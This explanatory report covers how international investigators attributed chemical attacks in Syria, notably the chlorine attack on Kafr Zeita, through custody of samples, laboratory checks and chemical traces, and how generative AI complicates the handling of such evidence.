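# Credible attribution of chemical attacks when evidence can be synthesized

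## Who investigates chemical attacks and what their findings mean

Attribution of a chemical attack is a finding that a named person, unit, group or state carried it out. International investigators have made most of their recent attributions in the Syrian civil war, where they found that both Bashar al-Assad's government and the Islamic State group (ISIS, or ISIL in UN documents) used toxic chemicals as weapons. Investigators work from environmental and medical samples, the remains of munitions, video, witness statements and official documents. Generative AI models can now produce convincing video, images, audio and text, which makes some of this evidence easier to fabricate. They also make it easier for perpetrators to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

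Investigators often have to judge an attack without visiting the site. On the evening of 1 October 2016 a yellow pressurised cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital in Kafr Zeita, a town north of the Syrian city of Hama. It ruptured and released chlorine, which injured 35 named people and affected dozens more. In the fifth report of its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which identifies perpetrators, OPCW (2026) attributed the attack to the Syrian Arab Air Force. The team opened its investigation in March 2024. Assad's government refused it entry, and it could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, so it relied on what others were willing to supply: over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements, laboratory data on 13 samples, and the cylinder, which had reached the OPCW in April 2017. After Assad fell in December 2024 the new authorities let the team into the country,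 but security and logistics kept it from visiting Kafr Zeita before it finished its work. Its experts thought that such a late visit would add little evidence about who was responsible.

### The Convention and the OPCW

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, outlawed production and stockpiling as well. Its members run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All members meet in the Conference of the States Parties, a smaller Executive Council handles business between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. Each member must declare the chemical weapons it holds, and for most of the OPCW's life the inspectors' main job was to check those declarations and watch the stockpiles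 being destroyed.

The Convention also covers ordinary industrial chemicals if someone intends to use them as weapons. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for attacking a town. A chlorine cylinder in an army depot therefore proves little by itself, while a sarin bomb has no innocent explanation.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. It declared a weapons programme, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, but the declaration was incomplete. In the OPCW's May 2026 monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, the Director-General counted 26 issues raised about the declaration since 2014, of which Syria and the OPCW had resolved seven.

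The OPCW may investigate suspected use only on a member's territory, and Syria was not yet a member, so the United Nations ran the first Syrian inquiry. Under the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, he can send experts to establish whether an attack took place, and the OPCW lends him staff and laboratories. The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the Syrian mission. According to *To Blame or Not to Blame?*, a chapter of al-bab's online history of the Syrian attacks and their deniers, the mission had no mandate to assign blame, and neither had the UN's investigations of the 1980s. After Syria joined, the OPCW took charge and the UN supported it. The Secretary-General's mechanism remains the route for investigating attacks in the few states still outside the Convention.

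### Establishing an attack and naming the attacker

In April 2014, as reports of chlorine attacks multiplied, OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü created the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM). Its task was to establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in Syria, but not to identify the attacker. Its first assignment covered three villages, including Kafr Zeita, where attackers fired on its convoy in May 2014 and forced it to turn back. The team collected evidence by other means and reported that September, with high confidence, that chlorine was the weapon. The website al-bab counted 17 FFM reports between June 2014 and March 2019, covering only a small share of the alleged attacks.

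Naming the attacker needed a separate mandate. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), a joint UN-OPCW body, to identify those behind attacks that the FFM had found to be real or likely. Over two years the JIM attributed four attacks to Syrian government forces, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and two mustard gas attacks to ISIS. Assad's government called the FFM reports behind these findings unprofessional and politicised. Russia, Assad's ally, rejected the FFM's account of Khan Shaykhun, and in November 2017 it blocked a further renewal of the JIM's mandate. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, described this more mildly in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), saying that the Council's members had "faced disagreements". The JIM ended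 with several important cases uninvestigated. In April 2018, days after the attack on Douma, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a successor.

Supporters of attribution then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Sixty-five members asked for a special session of the Conference, which adopted decision C-SS-4/DEC.3 on 27 June 2018. In paragraph 10, the Conference instructed the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and Arias created the IIT to do it. The team began work in June 2019. It may investigate only incidents where the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the JIM reached no final conclusion.

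The IIT thus starts from the FFM's finding, so a mistake by the FFM could carry over into an attribution. To guard against this in the Kafr Zeita case, the team asked for the FFM's underlying data and consulted nine outside experts and specialists who had not worked on the incident before. It also commissioned two designated laboratories (ones the OPCW has tested and approved) and a forensic institute to carry out supplementary analyses of 12 samples.

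The mandate covers only Syria. Paragraph 19 of the same decision refers to universal attribution, but Arias told the Conference in November 2025 that this was a statement of principle, and that in 2018 the members would never have let the Secretariat set up such teams in any country it chose. If an attack happens elsewhere, the members have to decide case by case whether to set up a team to identify the perpetrators. Under paragraph 20, a state investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the Secretariat for technical help, but the state still runs the investigation.

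The evidence the IIT collects also goes to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which the UN General Assembly created in December 2016 to preserve and analyse evidence of serious crimes in Syria. The IIIM prepares case files for courts that have jurisdiction over those crimes but does not try anyone itself. The OPCW must give it relevant information, as far as the OPCW's confidentiality rules and each witness's consent allow.

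### What "reasonable grounds" means

The FFM and the IIT both report what they have "reasonable grounds" to believe. For the IIT, that means having enough reliable information to identify those involved, which the team establishes by checking whether separate kinds of evidence support one another. Commissions of inquiry and other international fact-finding bodies use the same standard. It is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an attribution can meet it without being strong enough for a criminal conviction.

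The IIT states that it is not a judicial body and cannot assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. It establishes facts, such as whether a helicopter under a certain command dropped a cylinder, and leaves others to decide the legal questions of whether the act was wrongful and what consequences follow.

The aftermath of the first report, on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah, illustrates this division. The IIT published the report in April 2020. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and the rest of its chemical weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of its rights, including its vote. Member states imposed the penalty after their own deliberation, and the Council restored the vote on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change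 in circumstances", as quoted by DW.

This distinction is easily lost in public statements. In SNHR (2026), the Syrian Network for Human Rights welcomed the Kafr Zeita report, saying it had "confirmed" the regime's use of chemical weapons, which is a stronger word than the IIT used. The group also described itself as a primary source for all the IIT's reports. Organisations that supply evidence often have a firm view of who is guilty, so investigators have reason to check their material, but hardly to refuse it.

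The five reports cover seven incidents.

| Place | Date of attack | Agent | Party named | IIT report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian Arab Air Force | First, April 2020 |
| Ltamenah | 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force | First, April 2020 |
| Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian Arab Air Force | First, April 2020 |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force | Second, April 2021 |
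| Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force | Third, January 2023 |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | ISIS | Fourth, February 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force | Fifth, January 2026 |

Some of these findings are very specific. In a passage reproduced in al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime* (2020), the IIT identified the aircraft used on 30 March 2017 as an Su-22 and named its brigade, the airbase it left from and the model of bomb. For Kafr Zeita, it found that the helicopter was under the control of the Tiger Forces, a government unit, and identified the commander, whose name the OPCW blacked out in the public version.

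### Access to Syria since December 2024

Until Assad fled on 8 December 2024, no member of the IIT had entered Syria for the team's work. In February 2025 Arias took an IIT member to Damascus, where President Ahmed al-Sharaa promised full access. The IIT returned in June and again in September, when officials gave it documents on Kafr Zeita. No Syrian government had previously cooperated with an IIT investigation.

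A permanent OPCW presence in Damascus followed in October 2025. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), a single Office of Special Missions now coordinates checks of Syria's declaration, fact-finding and the identification of perpetrators. Fact-finding inside Syria resumed in November 2025. In December a team visited and documented the site of an alleged attack in the Aleppo area and took samples. The Secretariat has also asked for military logs, daily reports and flight records, and as of March 2026 it was preparing a report on 16 further incidents.

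The larger discoveries have come from the search for undeclared weapons. OPCW staff left the country on 17 March 2026 because of the security situation, but by early May a team was working in the northern coastal and central areas, where it found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. SANA's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026) reports that some of the bombs were of the type that fell on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta. SANA is the Syrian state news agency, but UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) also reported the Ghouta match. SANA's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026) covers the November statement to the Conference by the new Director-General, Sabrina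 Dallafior. She said that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August and had this month found what they believe to be production or delivery equipment.

Finding a bomb of the right model in a government store helps to show where a weapon came from, but not who ordered a particular strike. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, regards the lack of evidence about who gave the orders as the main obstacle to prosecutions. He argues in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the new documents may supply that evidence. The government said it had handed over around 100,000 of them by October (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*).

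Even with access to sites, inspectors can miss or lose evidence. The OPCW has information on more than 100 locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and by late May 2026 it had visited a little over 20. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the Syrian authorities reported the site to the OPCW, and the Syrian army has opened an investigation. Destroying old munitions makes the country safer but can also destroy evidence, so the OPCW's Secretariat has included evidence preservation in its talks with Damascus about fast on-site destruction.

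Syria's new government has reasons to display evidence that Assad's government had strong reasons to hide. Abdulghany, a critic of the old regime, writes that cooperation serves to present Syria as a responsible partner and to ease sanctions. According to the United Nations summary of a Security Council meeting in June 2026, Russia's delegate said the OPCW was rushing to assign blame for what it had just found and had long ago compromised itself. None of this is evidence that anyone planted the weapons, but it does mean that documents and objects supplied by the new authorities need the same scrutiny as those supplied by the old regime's opponents.

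### Staging, synthetic evidence and mistaken inference

Critics of an attribution often call it fabricated. The word can cover three quite different allegations, and each calls for a different test.

Staging means arranging a scene, objects or people to imitate an attack and blame another party. The IIT seriously considered two ways the Kafr Zeita attack could have been staged. In the first, somebody released a real chemical on the spot and set down a cylinder left over from an earlier strike, so the casualties were real but the wrong party was blamed. In the second, there was no chemical attack, and somebody placed an empty commercial cylinder while people acted out symptoms for the camera. Investigators test such claims mainly by checking whether the metal, paint, damage and patients look as they would after a real attack.

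Synthetic evidence is video, images, audio, text or data that a generative model produced and someone presents as a record of real events. Staged footage is different because a camera recorded actors at a real place and time, so matching the landscape to satellite images will not expose it. A generated film has no recorded event behind it, so the investigator's main question is where the file came from. The Syrian attacks in the table all date from 2015 to 2018, before models could generate convincing video, so footage with a reliable record from those years has some protection. Documents that surface in 2026 lack that protection, which is one reason for investigators to care about the original paper as well as the scans.

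People can also draw the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential report by the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland, which had tested samples for the OPCW after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England. The laboratory had detected BZ, an incapacitating agent, and Lavrov suggested that this had poisoned the Skripals, rather than the nerve agent Novichok. But as al-bab explains, the BZ was in a control sample, which the OPCW had included to check the laboratories' work. Investigators can make this kind of error too, and critics of the Douma report accuse them of it, alongside claims of staging.

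When the IIT attributed the Saraqib attack to the Syrian air force, Damascus dismissed the finding as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Until a critic says whether the problem is in the scene, the files or the reasoning, investigators can do little to respond except publish their evidence for all three.

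## Custody and laboratory analysis of samples

A laboratory can establish that a blood sample carries traces of sarin exposure, but not whose blood it is or where the poisoning happened. Investigators answer those questions with the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample, where and when, from collection to analysis. Anyone who alleges that samples are false has to find a point in that record where somebody could have added, removed or exchanged something.

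### The route of one blood sample

On 8 April 2017, four days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the FFM visited three hospitals in Turkey, which the OPCW calls only "a neighbouring country". One patient, who had helped rescue casualties, remembered going to a shelter and then waking up in the hospital. The FFM's final report on the attack, OPCW (2017), lists his blood sample as 1304/P.

Hospital staff drew the blood with equipment and vials that the FFM had brought, while inspectors watched. This guards against substitution at the source, for example with a vial prepared beforehand. The inspectors took custody of the samples at once, identified each patient by number, and kept the list of names themselves.

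Inspectors photograph the packaging and sealing of a sample, complete the paperwork and close the package with a numbered, tamper-proof seal. Anyone who opens the package in transit has to break the seal, and the number on a replacement will not match the form. The samples stay under seal or in the physical possession of a team member. Staff check every seal and document before a consignment changes hands, and only then issue receipts. If a seal is later found broken, investigators know who was holding the package when it was broken.

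Staff separated the blood into plasma and cells before it left the country and divided each patient's blood into three portions. On 12 April the samples reached the OPCW Laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague. According to an annex to the OPCW's Kafr Zeita report, laboratory staff compare each sample's code, description and seal number with the documents, which would reveal a swap or mix-up in transit. If a sample has arrived intact, they divide it into fresh containers, sometimes after extracting the chemicals with a solvent.

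They then pack the portions with control samples, which the OPCW Laboratory analyses in detail before dispatch. A positive control contains a known substance, so a laboratory that fails to report it has either made a mistake or concealed something. A negative control contains nothing of interest, so a laboratory that reports a chemical agent in it has either contaminated its equipment or invented the result. The BZ that Sergei Lavrov cited in the Skripal case came from a control sample.

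Two designated laboratories receive the portions. Each checks the seals again against the custody form, analyses authentic and control samples under written instructions from the OPCW Laboratory, and keeps its own custody record. Both must work under ISO/IEC 17025, the international quality standard for testing laboratories. The investigators then compare the two sets of results. For the Khan Shaykhun blood, the two laboratories agreed, and sample 1304/P showed exposure to sarin or a similar substance. The blood had been divided into three portions, presumably to leave one in reserve for a later test.

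Using two laboratories protects against error or dishonesty in one of them, but not against contamination or tampering before the sample was divided, because both laboratories would then analyse the same compromised material. To guard against that, investigators depend on how the sample was handled before it was divided and on whether the pattern of results makes sense. For example, seven of the ten patients whose blood the FFM saw drawn in the hospitals tested positive, and one of the other three appeared to have ordinary injuries. Somebody who had doctored the whole batch would probably have produced ten positives.

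### How laboratories earn and lose designation

The OPCW tests laboratories at least once a year with samples of its own. The tests are qualitative. A laboratory must identify any chemicals relevant to the Convention in a sample, out of a practically unlimited range. One laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the answers. Participants have 15 days from opening the samples to file their report, according to *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), a statement by Dstl, the British defence laboratory at Porton Down. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the programme also covers chain of custody and reporting. Laboratories need a separate designation to analyse blood and urine. This work requires more sensitive instruments and has its own tests.

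To be designated for environmental samples, a laboratory needs outside accreditation for this kind of analysis. It must also have entered at least three of the last five tests and earned three A grades, or two As and a B, in the last three it entered. If it later does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it authentic samples.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. The only laboratories with a C or a D among their three latest grades were one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The list also includes two laboratories in Russia, two in China and one in Iran. Both Russian laboratories scored an A in each of their last three tests, slightly better than Porton Down, whose last three began with a B in 2023.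 These results make it hard to argue that the OPCW trusts only Western laboratories.

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories handled a particular case. This secrecy shields them from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the two laboratories came from countries on the same side of a dispute. A good test record does not prove that a laboratory is honest, because the laboratory knows when it is being tested. Partly for that reason, each real consignment includes controls.

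### Custody of digital files

Witnesses to the Khan Shaykhun attack gave the FFM 415 photographs, 178 videos and six audio files during interviews. Opening a file can change its metadata, which records when, where and on what device it was made. Inspectors therefore locked memory cards before viewing them. They also copied the original files, made separate working copies and entered everything in an evidence log.

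The IIT had more than 980 gigabytes of material on Kafr Zeita alone. It keeps its files on a network with no outside connection, so an intruder cannot reach them over the internet. Staff use designated terminals and see only what their role requires, with separate permissions to read, create and modify records. The system logs what users do in audit trails that nobody can alter or delete, so an employee with permission to change a record could not do so without leaving a trace. It also records every movement and transfer of each item, physical or digital. The team saves relevant results from its searches of open sources.

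These measures preserve a file as the team received it, whether the file is genuine or false. They help against synthetic evidence mostly by logging the date each file arrived, which can show that it is older than the models that could have generated it. However, outsiders have to trust the log, because the IIT by default gives information from external sources the OPCW's highest confidentiality classification.

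### Samples that local groups collect

Inspectors prefer to take their own samples. In Douma, they collected all the environmental samples from the site themselves, with Syrian government representatives present (OPCW, 2018). Such access was unusual. For the attacks on Ltamenah on 30 March 2017 (OPCW, 2017) and on Saraqib (OPCW, 2018), the FFM worked with environmental samples it received from others.

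In the Khan Shaykhun investigation, the FFM received both kinds of material. It had the blood from the hospitals and specimens from three autopsies that its members attended on 5 April. Medical staff inside Syria supplied further blood, urine and hair, taken with no inspector present. Local non-governmental organisations had collected the two dead birds and the hair from a dead goat that the team received on 12 and 13 April, and the clothing and soil that it received on 13 April. Some of the soil came from the crater where witnesses placed the release. Other samples arrived as late as two months after the attack.

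The FFM acknowledged that its members could not choose where to sample, collect anything at the scene or document custody from the source. They asked for photographs, video and testimony to support each sample, and interviewed a person who had done the sampling. In most cases this gave them a good degree of confidence, but they wrote that the entire chain of custody "could not be categorically verified". They ranked evidence as primary, secondary or tertiary according to how many steps separated its source from the team, and listed the specimens they had seen taken in a separate table.

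Custody gaps matter even if everyone is honest. A volunteer working under the threat of another air strike may reuse a container, touch two samples with the same glove or write the wrong street on a label. An inspector who arrives weeks later will make fewer of these mistakes, but by then rain, traffic and shelling may have removed much of the evidence. The FFM therefore weighed early samples with imperfect custody against its own late ones, without assuming that its own would always be better.

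Investigators can sometimes close a gap in custody afterwards. The cylinder from Kafr Zeita spent six months outside OPCW custody, but a munitions specialist measured it, compared it with photographs taken the morning after the attack and concluded that it was the same cylinder. Because the OPCW had kept it, the IIT could take new samples of corrosion, paint and brass from it as late as October 2024. This would not have been possible with a soil sample that an earlier analysis had used up.

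### The dispute over Khan Shaykhun

Truthdig's *Syria's Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, an opinion article critical of the investigation, presents Russia's complaint that the FFM inspected neither the town nor Shayrat, the Syrian air base from which the weapons supposedly came, and relied on samples from victims who had fled to Turkey. Taken to its conclusion, this objection means that only samples collected by inspectors at the scene should count. Russia also treated the British nationality of both FFM team leaders as evidence of bias, an objection that better custody of the samples could not have resolved.

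The FFM's report had already answered most of this criticism. Khan Shaykhun lay outside government control, and the team had no permission to visit when it first deployed. The Director-General judged that the danger far outweighed what a visit could add. The inspectors had full custody of the specimens from the hospitals and autopsies, and called these "incontrovertible evidence" of exposure to sarin or a sarin-like substance. The blood samples prove that these people were poisoned, but not that the poisoning happened in Khan Shaykhun. To establish the place, the FFM relied on witnesses, medical records and environmental samples, whose custody was weaker, and it wrote more cautiously that the release had "most likely" begun at the crater.

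The Syrian government also gave the FFM environmental samples, along with an analysis by its Scientific Studies and Research Centre. The government did not hold the town, so somebody must have brought the samples out, and their early custody was no better than that of the opposition's samples. The Century Foundation reports that the samples from the two sides tested identically and matched the OPCW's biomedical samples, and that this helped to dispel the concerns about custody. Enemies who independently hand over matching samples are unlikely to have agreed on a forgery. The match does not show who released the sarin, and the witnesses whom Damascus presented gave a different account, in which a cloud rose from a "chemical warehouse".

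Russia had itself supplied evidence that inspectors did not collect. In an earlier case near Um Hosh, in the Aleppo region, it gave the OPCW a mortar shell with traces of sulfur mustard, according to The New Arab's *UN: Sarin gas found in Khan Sheikhoun probe samples*. The OPCW, which could not visit that site either, also reviewed blood from two injured women. A strict rule that only inspectors' samples count would have excluded the Russian shell.

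Such a rule would also let a government that refuses entry, as Assad's did, decide whether there can be any evidence from a site. It is better to accept samples from others, give them less weight and look for independent support, roughly as the FFM did. The team did no forensic analysis of the metadata in the files that witnesses gave it, an omission that looks more serious now than it did then. The IIT has since asked specialists to check the location and metadata of images that support a sample.

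### What a forger could add to a sample

The records that support a third-party sample are now much easier to fabricate than they were in 2017. The table covers the main kinds.

| Supporting record | What a forger could produce | What is still hard to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs or video of the sampling | A person in protective clothing filling a jar beside a crater | A match with the real ground and with pictures that other people took there |
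| Coordinates and time in the file | Any values, using ordinary editing software | The original phone or memory card |
| Collection forms and labels | A completed form with plausible handwriting and signatures | The original paper, and a collector who can answer questions about it |
| Laboratory report | Convincing text, tables and graphs | Remaining material that another laboratory can test |

A group could use a model to fabricate a complete set of records for a sarin attack on a village where nothing had happened, but the designated laboratories would find no sign of sarin in the soil. To fake the samples too, the group would need either sarin, which very few people have access to, or material from a place where somebody had used it. Investigators may already hold samples from that place for comparison.

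Relabelling is the more dangerous possibility. If someone presents soil from a real attack as coming from another town or day, both laboratories will correctly report sarin, and only the sample's paperwork will be false. Synthetic records make this fraud easier. Investigators would have to catch it by other means, such as interviewing the collector, comparing samples from several sources or testing people who say they were exposed. Chemical markers of a particular production route can also link a sample to one batch of agent and so expose a false origin.

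Physical samples are a weaker safeguard against forgery when the suspected agent is chlorine, a legal industrial gas. Household bleach can leave some of the same traces, so a forger could obtain suitable material fairly easily. Agreement between two laboratories that chlorine was present is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack, and investigators depend more on finding effects that bleach or a planted cylinder would not produce.

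If a perpetrator dismisses a genuine form or photograph as synthetic, investigators can best answer with their own records: a receipt from the day of the handover, a filmed interview in which the collector explains the pictures, and a log entry that nobody can change. Local groups therefore have good reason to hand material over quickly, even if inspectors cannot come to them.

### Predicted spectra

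Laboratories identify chemicals by their spectra, the patterns that instruments record from them. A mass spectrometer, for example, gives molecules an electric charge, often breaking them up, and sorts the pieces by mass. The analyst compares the pattern with a library of known substances. Libraries cover only a fraction of existing chemicals, so a new agent may not match any entry.

AI models can now fill some of these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, describes two approaches. Forward models predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure, orders of magnitude faster than traditional quantum-physics calculations. Inverse models propose structures that could have produced a measured spectrum. The working group sees particular value in this for the nerve agents that the Convention's members added to its list of controlled chemicals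 in 2020, about which little public information exists.

Somebody could also present a predicted spectrum as a measurement. In a written report this would probably work, since few readers could tell a computed pattern from a recorded one. An expert would ask for the instrument's raw files, which contain noise specific to the machine, signals from everything else in the soil or blood, and overlapping peaks. The laboratory should also have the control samples it ran alongside. Raw data make forgery harder, but a model trained on one instrument's output might imitate much of this evidence too.

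The OPCW's procedure offers better protection because it does not rely on spectra submitted without samples. When the Syrian government supplied its own analysis of the Khan Shaykhun samples, the OPCW Laboratory and designated laboratories analysed the material again. A designated laboratory that invented its data would have to match a second laboratory's results and identify the contents of the positive controls, which it could hardly do without a real analysis.

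Public debate has no such protection. A forger could now produce a false report with the letterhead, tables and spectra of a designated laboratory. Journalists would find it difficult to check because the OPCW keeps secret which laboratories it used.

Predicted spectra could also leave genuine findings open to challenge. If investigators identified a new agent only by matching it to a computed spectrum, the accused state could say, with some justification, that the key evidence came from a model. The working group accepts that such methods must be legally defensible and calls for testing them against reference standards with the designated laboratories. Investigators should treat a predicted match as a lead and base the identification on a measured reference.

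### The OPCW working group on AI

The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and worked through 2025. Its terms of reference included the reliability of data and the prediction and generation of spectra. In March 2026 it concluded that AI was already reshaping the areas of chemistry that matter to the Convention. It made 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW hire AI specialists, use AI under expert review to process members' declarations, evaluate models that help to identify chemicals, and draw up indicators of misuse. In their slide presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that human control must remain central.

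None of the 16 recommendations deals with fabricated evidence of an attack. The proposed indicators of misuse, such as unusual queries on platforms that plan chemical syntheses, concern people who use AI to obtain or design toxic chemicals. The "Potential for misuse" passage in the group's chapter on data prediction covers the search for new poisons and the design of molecules that an AI detector classifies as harmless. In the latter case a real agent goes undetected, but an investigator of an alleged attack also has to worry about convincing data for an agent that was never there.

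The passage ends with a warning that the integrity and provenance of training data, model parameters and analytical outputs will become a critical challenge as the OPCW and its members rely more on AI. Elsewhere the group points to existing standards for digital watermarks and for codes that identify content as a way to protect and check data for AI applications. Investigators could adapt them for the photographs and forms that accompany a sample.

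In the chapter on training, the group suggests that exercises could include simulated social media so that trainees practise responding to disinformation. The OPCW could also give its trainees a genuine sample with a forged collection record, since its laboratories are least able to detect that combination.

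## Chemical traces that distinguish real attacks from staged ones

Detecting chlorine proves little by itself, so investigators of a suspected chlorine attack look for a combination of traces that escaping gas would leave and that someone faking the scene probably could not reproduce.

For example, the fifth report of the OPCW's IIT covers its analysis of 12 samples from the Kafr Zeita cylinder, taken eight years after the attack. Six were of corrosion on the steel, four were of paint and two came from the remnant of the brass valve in the cylinder's neck. A chemist who specialises in chlorine markers helped to interpret the results.

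### Traces on the Kafr Zeita cylinder

Chlorine gas reacts with moisture in the air to form hypochlorous and hydrochloric acid, which corrode metal quickly. The chlorine ends up as chloride, the same ion as in table salt. The sodium hypochlorite in bleach also ends up as chloride. A high chloride reading on metal could therefore come from chlorine gas, bleach, hydrochloric acid or, near the coast, sea salt.

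Two designated laboratories measured the chloride in the cylinder's corroded steel. The inside contained 2.9 milligrams per gram. Steel that holds dry chlorine acquires a layer of iron chloride, so this fits a cylinder that had stored the gas, as the marking "CL2" on its head suggested. On the outside, two samples from the neck contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams per gram, while two from the body, only about 10 centimetres away, contained 0.2 and 0.3. Rust in inland countryside normally contains almost no chloride. The team concluded that chlorine had escaped from the top.

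Corrosion on the base ring, at the far end of the cylinder, fits this less well. It contained 0.6 milligrams per gram, more than twice as much as the body. The team attributes this to the cylinder tumbling down a slope after it hit the ground, which would have kept a regular gradient from forming further from the leak. That is plausible, but it would explain almost any reading at that end equally well.

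The paint gave a second measure of where the gas had been. Alkyd paint, the type on the cylinder, contains unsaturated fatty acids that chlorine attacks. Chemists commissioned by the IIT identified a chlorinated fatty acid, 9,10-dichlorooctadecanoic acid (DCOA), as a marker of this reaction. Two designated laboratories found DCOA in the paint at the base of the neck, and one measured 21 times as much there as in the paint about 60 centimetres away on the body. The three body samples had similar levels, so the amount did not decline further along the cylinder.

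Bleach can also produce DCOA, as the team notes in a footnote. It is the less likely source because chlorine gas dissolves in fatty materials such as dried paint, while the sodium hypochlorite in bleach does not. The marker is also new, so chemists have had little time to learn how it behaves on paint that has weathered outdoors, or how much of it a heavy dose of bleach would leave.

The cylinder's valve provides the best evidence for distinguishing chlorine gas from its substitutes. Yellow brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine removes the zinc from its surface, leaving a red-brown layer of copper. A national forensic laboratory measured 62.0% copper in the bulk of the metal, 95.9% on the inner surface and 94.2% on the outer. Brass that the laboratory exposed to chlorine gas for comparison had 90.2% copper at the surface. The missing zinc had formed a white crust of zinc chloride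 and zinc oxide on top of the copper. Extracts from the corrosion on the inner side of the valve contained six times as much chloride as those from the outer side, which fits long storage of chlorine inside the cylinder.

The forensic laboratory also tested how three substances change the colour of similar brass. Concentrated chlorine gas turned it red-brown within 30 minutes, fast enough to explain the colour in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. Sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, turned it black-green. This result matters most for detecting staging, because a forger on a small budget might well use bleach, which would raise the chloride readings and could leave DCOA but would turn the valve the wrong colour. Hydrochloric acid produced only a limited brown tint within 24 hours. It would account for chloride and rust, but it is not one of the reactive forms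 of chlorine that produce DCOA.

| Trace | Counts against | Could still come from |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride inside the cylinder | A cylinder that never held chlorine | A commercial chlorine cylinder emptied long before |
| More chloride at the neck than on the body | Ordinary rust | Bleach or acid applied at the top |
| More DCOA at the neck than on the body | Ordinary rust, salt, hydrochloric acid | Bleach applied at the top |
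| Copper-rich surface and red-brown colour on the valve | Bleach, hydrochloric acid | Chlorine gas released in any way, perhaps some untested chemical |

The IIT considers chlorine gas the only plausible cause of the discoloration. The tests covered only three substances, and other chemicals can remove zinc from brass. But the case for chlorine gas also rests on the chloride and the DCOA, which an untested chemical would have to explain as well.

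### An empty cylinder brought to the scene

The first staging hypothesis that the IIT tested on chemical grounds was that somebody brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley and made it look like the remains of a chlorine bomb. This would have required rupturing and deforming the cylinder. The IIT ruled out explosives as the means because the FFM had found no traces of them on the metal.

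The forger would then have needed to reproduce the chemical traces. Chlorine gas is the only single substance that produces all of them, so a forger without chlorine would have needed several chemicals, in amounts that decreased from the neck to the body. The IIT judged that this would take a well-trained team of highly skilled chemists, found no evidence of one, and called the hypothesis highly unlikely.

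The argument does not rule out a forger who had chlorine. Anyone who could get a commercial cylinder could perhaps have got a full one, and releasing the gas on the ground would have left much the same chloride, DCOA and copper. The chemistry shows only that chlorine gas escaped through the broken top of this cylinder, which is a weaker claim than the IIT's conclusion that the chemical pattern fits no scenario except the use of chlorine gas as a weapon. To exclude a release on the ground, the team needed evidence that the cylinder had fallen from a helicopter.

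However, this physical evidence is very strong against a forger without chlorine, because even the best image generator cannot alter the copper content of the valve. The OPCW has the cylinder and can have another laboratory repeat the measurements if a state disputes them.

### A cylinder reused from an earlier attack

In the second hypothesis, the cylinder was used as a chlorine weapon in an earlier attack elsewhere, and somebody then moved it to Kafr Zeita. Every laboratory result would have been the same. The chloride, the DCOA and the copper layer indicate that chlorine escaped, but not when, and by 2024 eight years of corrosion had hidden any difference a few weeks might have made.

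The IIT therefore relied on photographs. Those taken the morning after the attack show a vivid red-brown surface where the valve had broken. In photographs from April 2017, when the FFM received the cylinder, a pale crust covers the same surface. To estimate how quickly this change happens, the team examined the cylinder from the chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018. Its valve was photographed less than 12 hours after that attack and again by the FFM 14 days later, when the colour had visibly changed. The team inferred that the Kafr Zeita valve had been exposed to chlorine very recently when it was first photographed. It knew of no other reported chlorine-cylinder attack nearby in the relevant period, and it ruled the hypothesis out with confidence.

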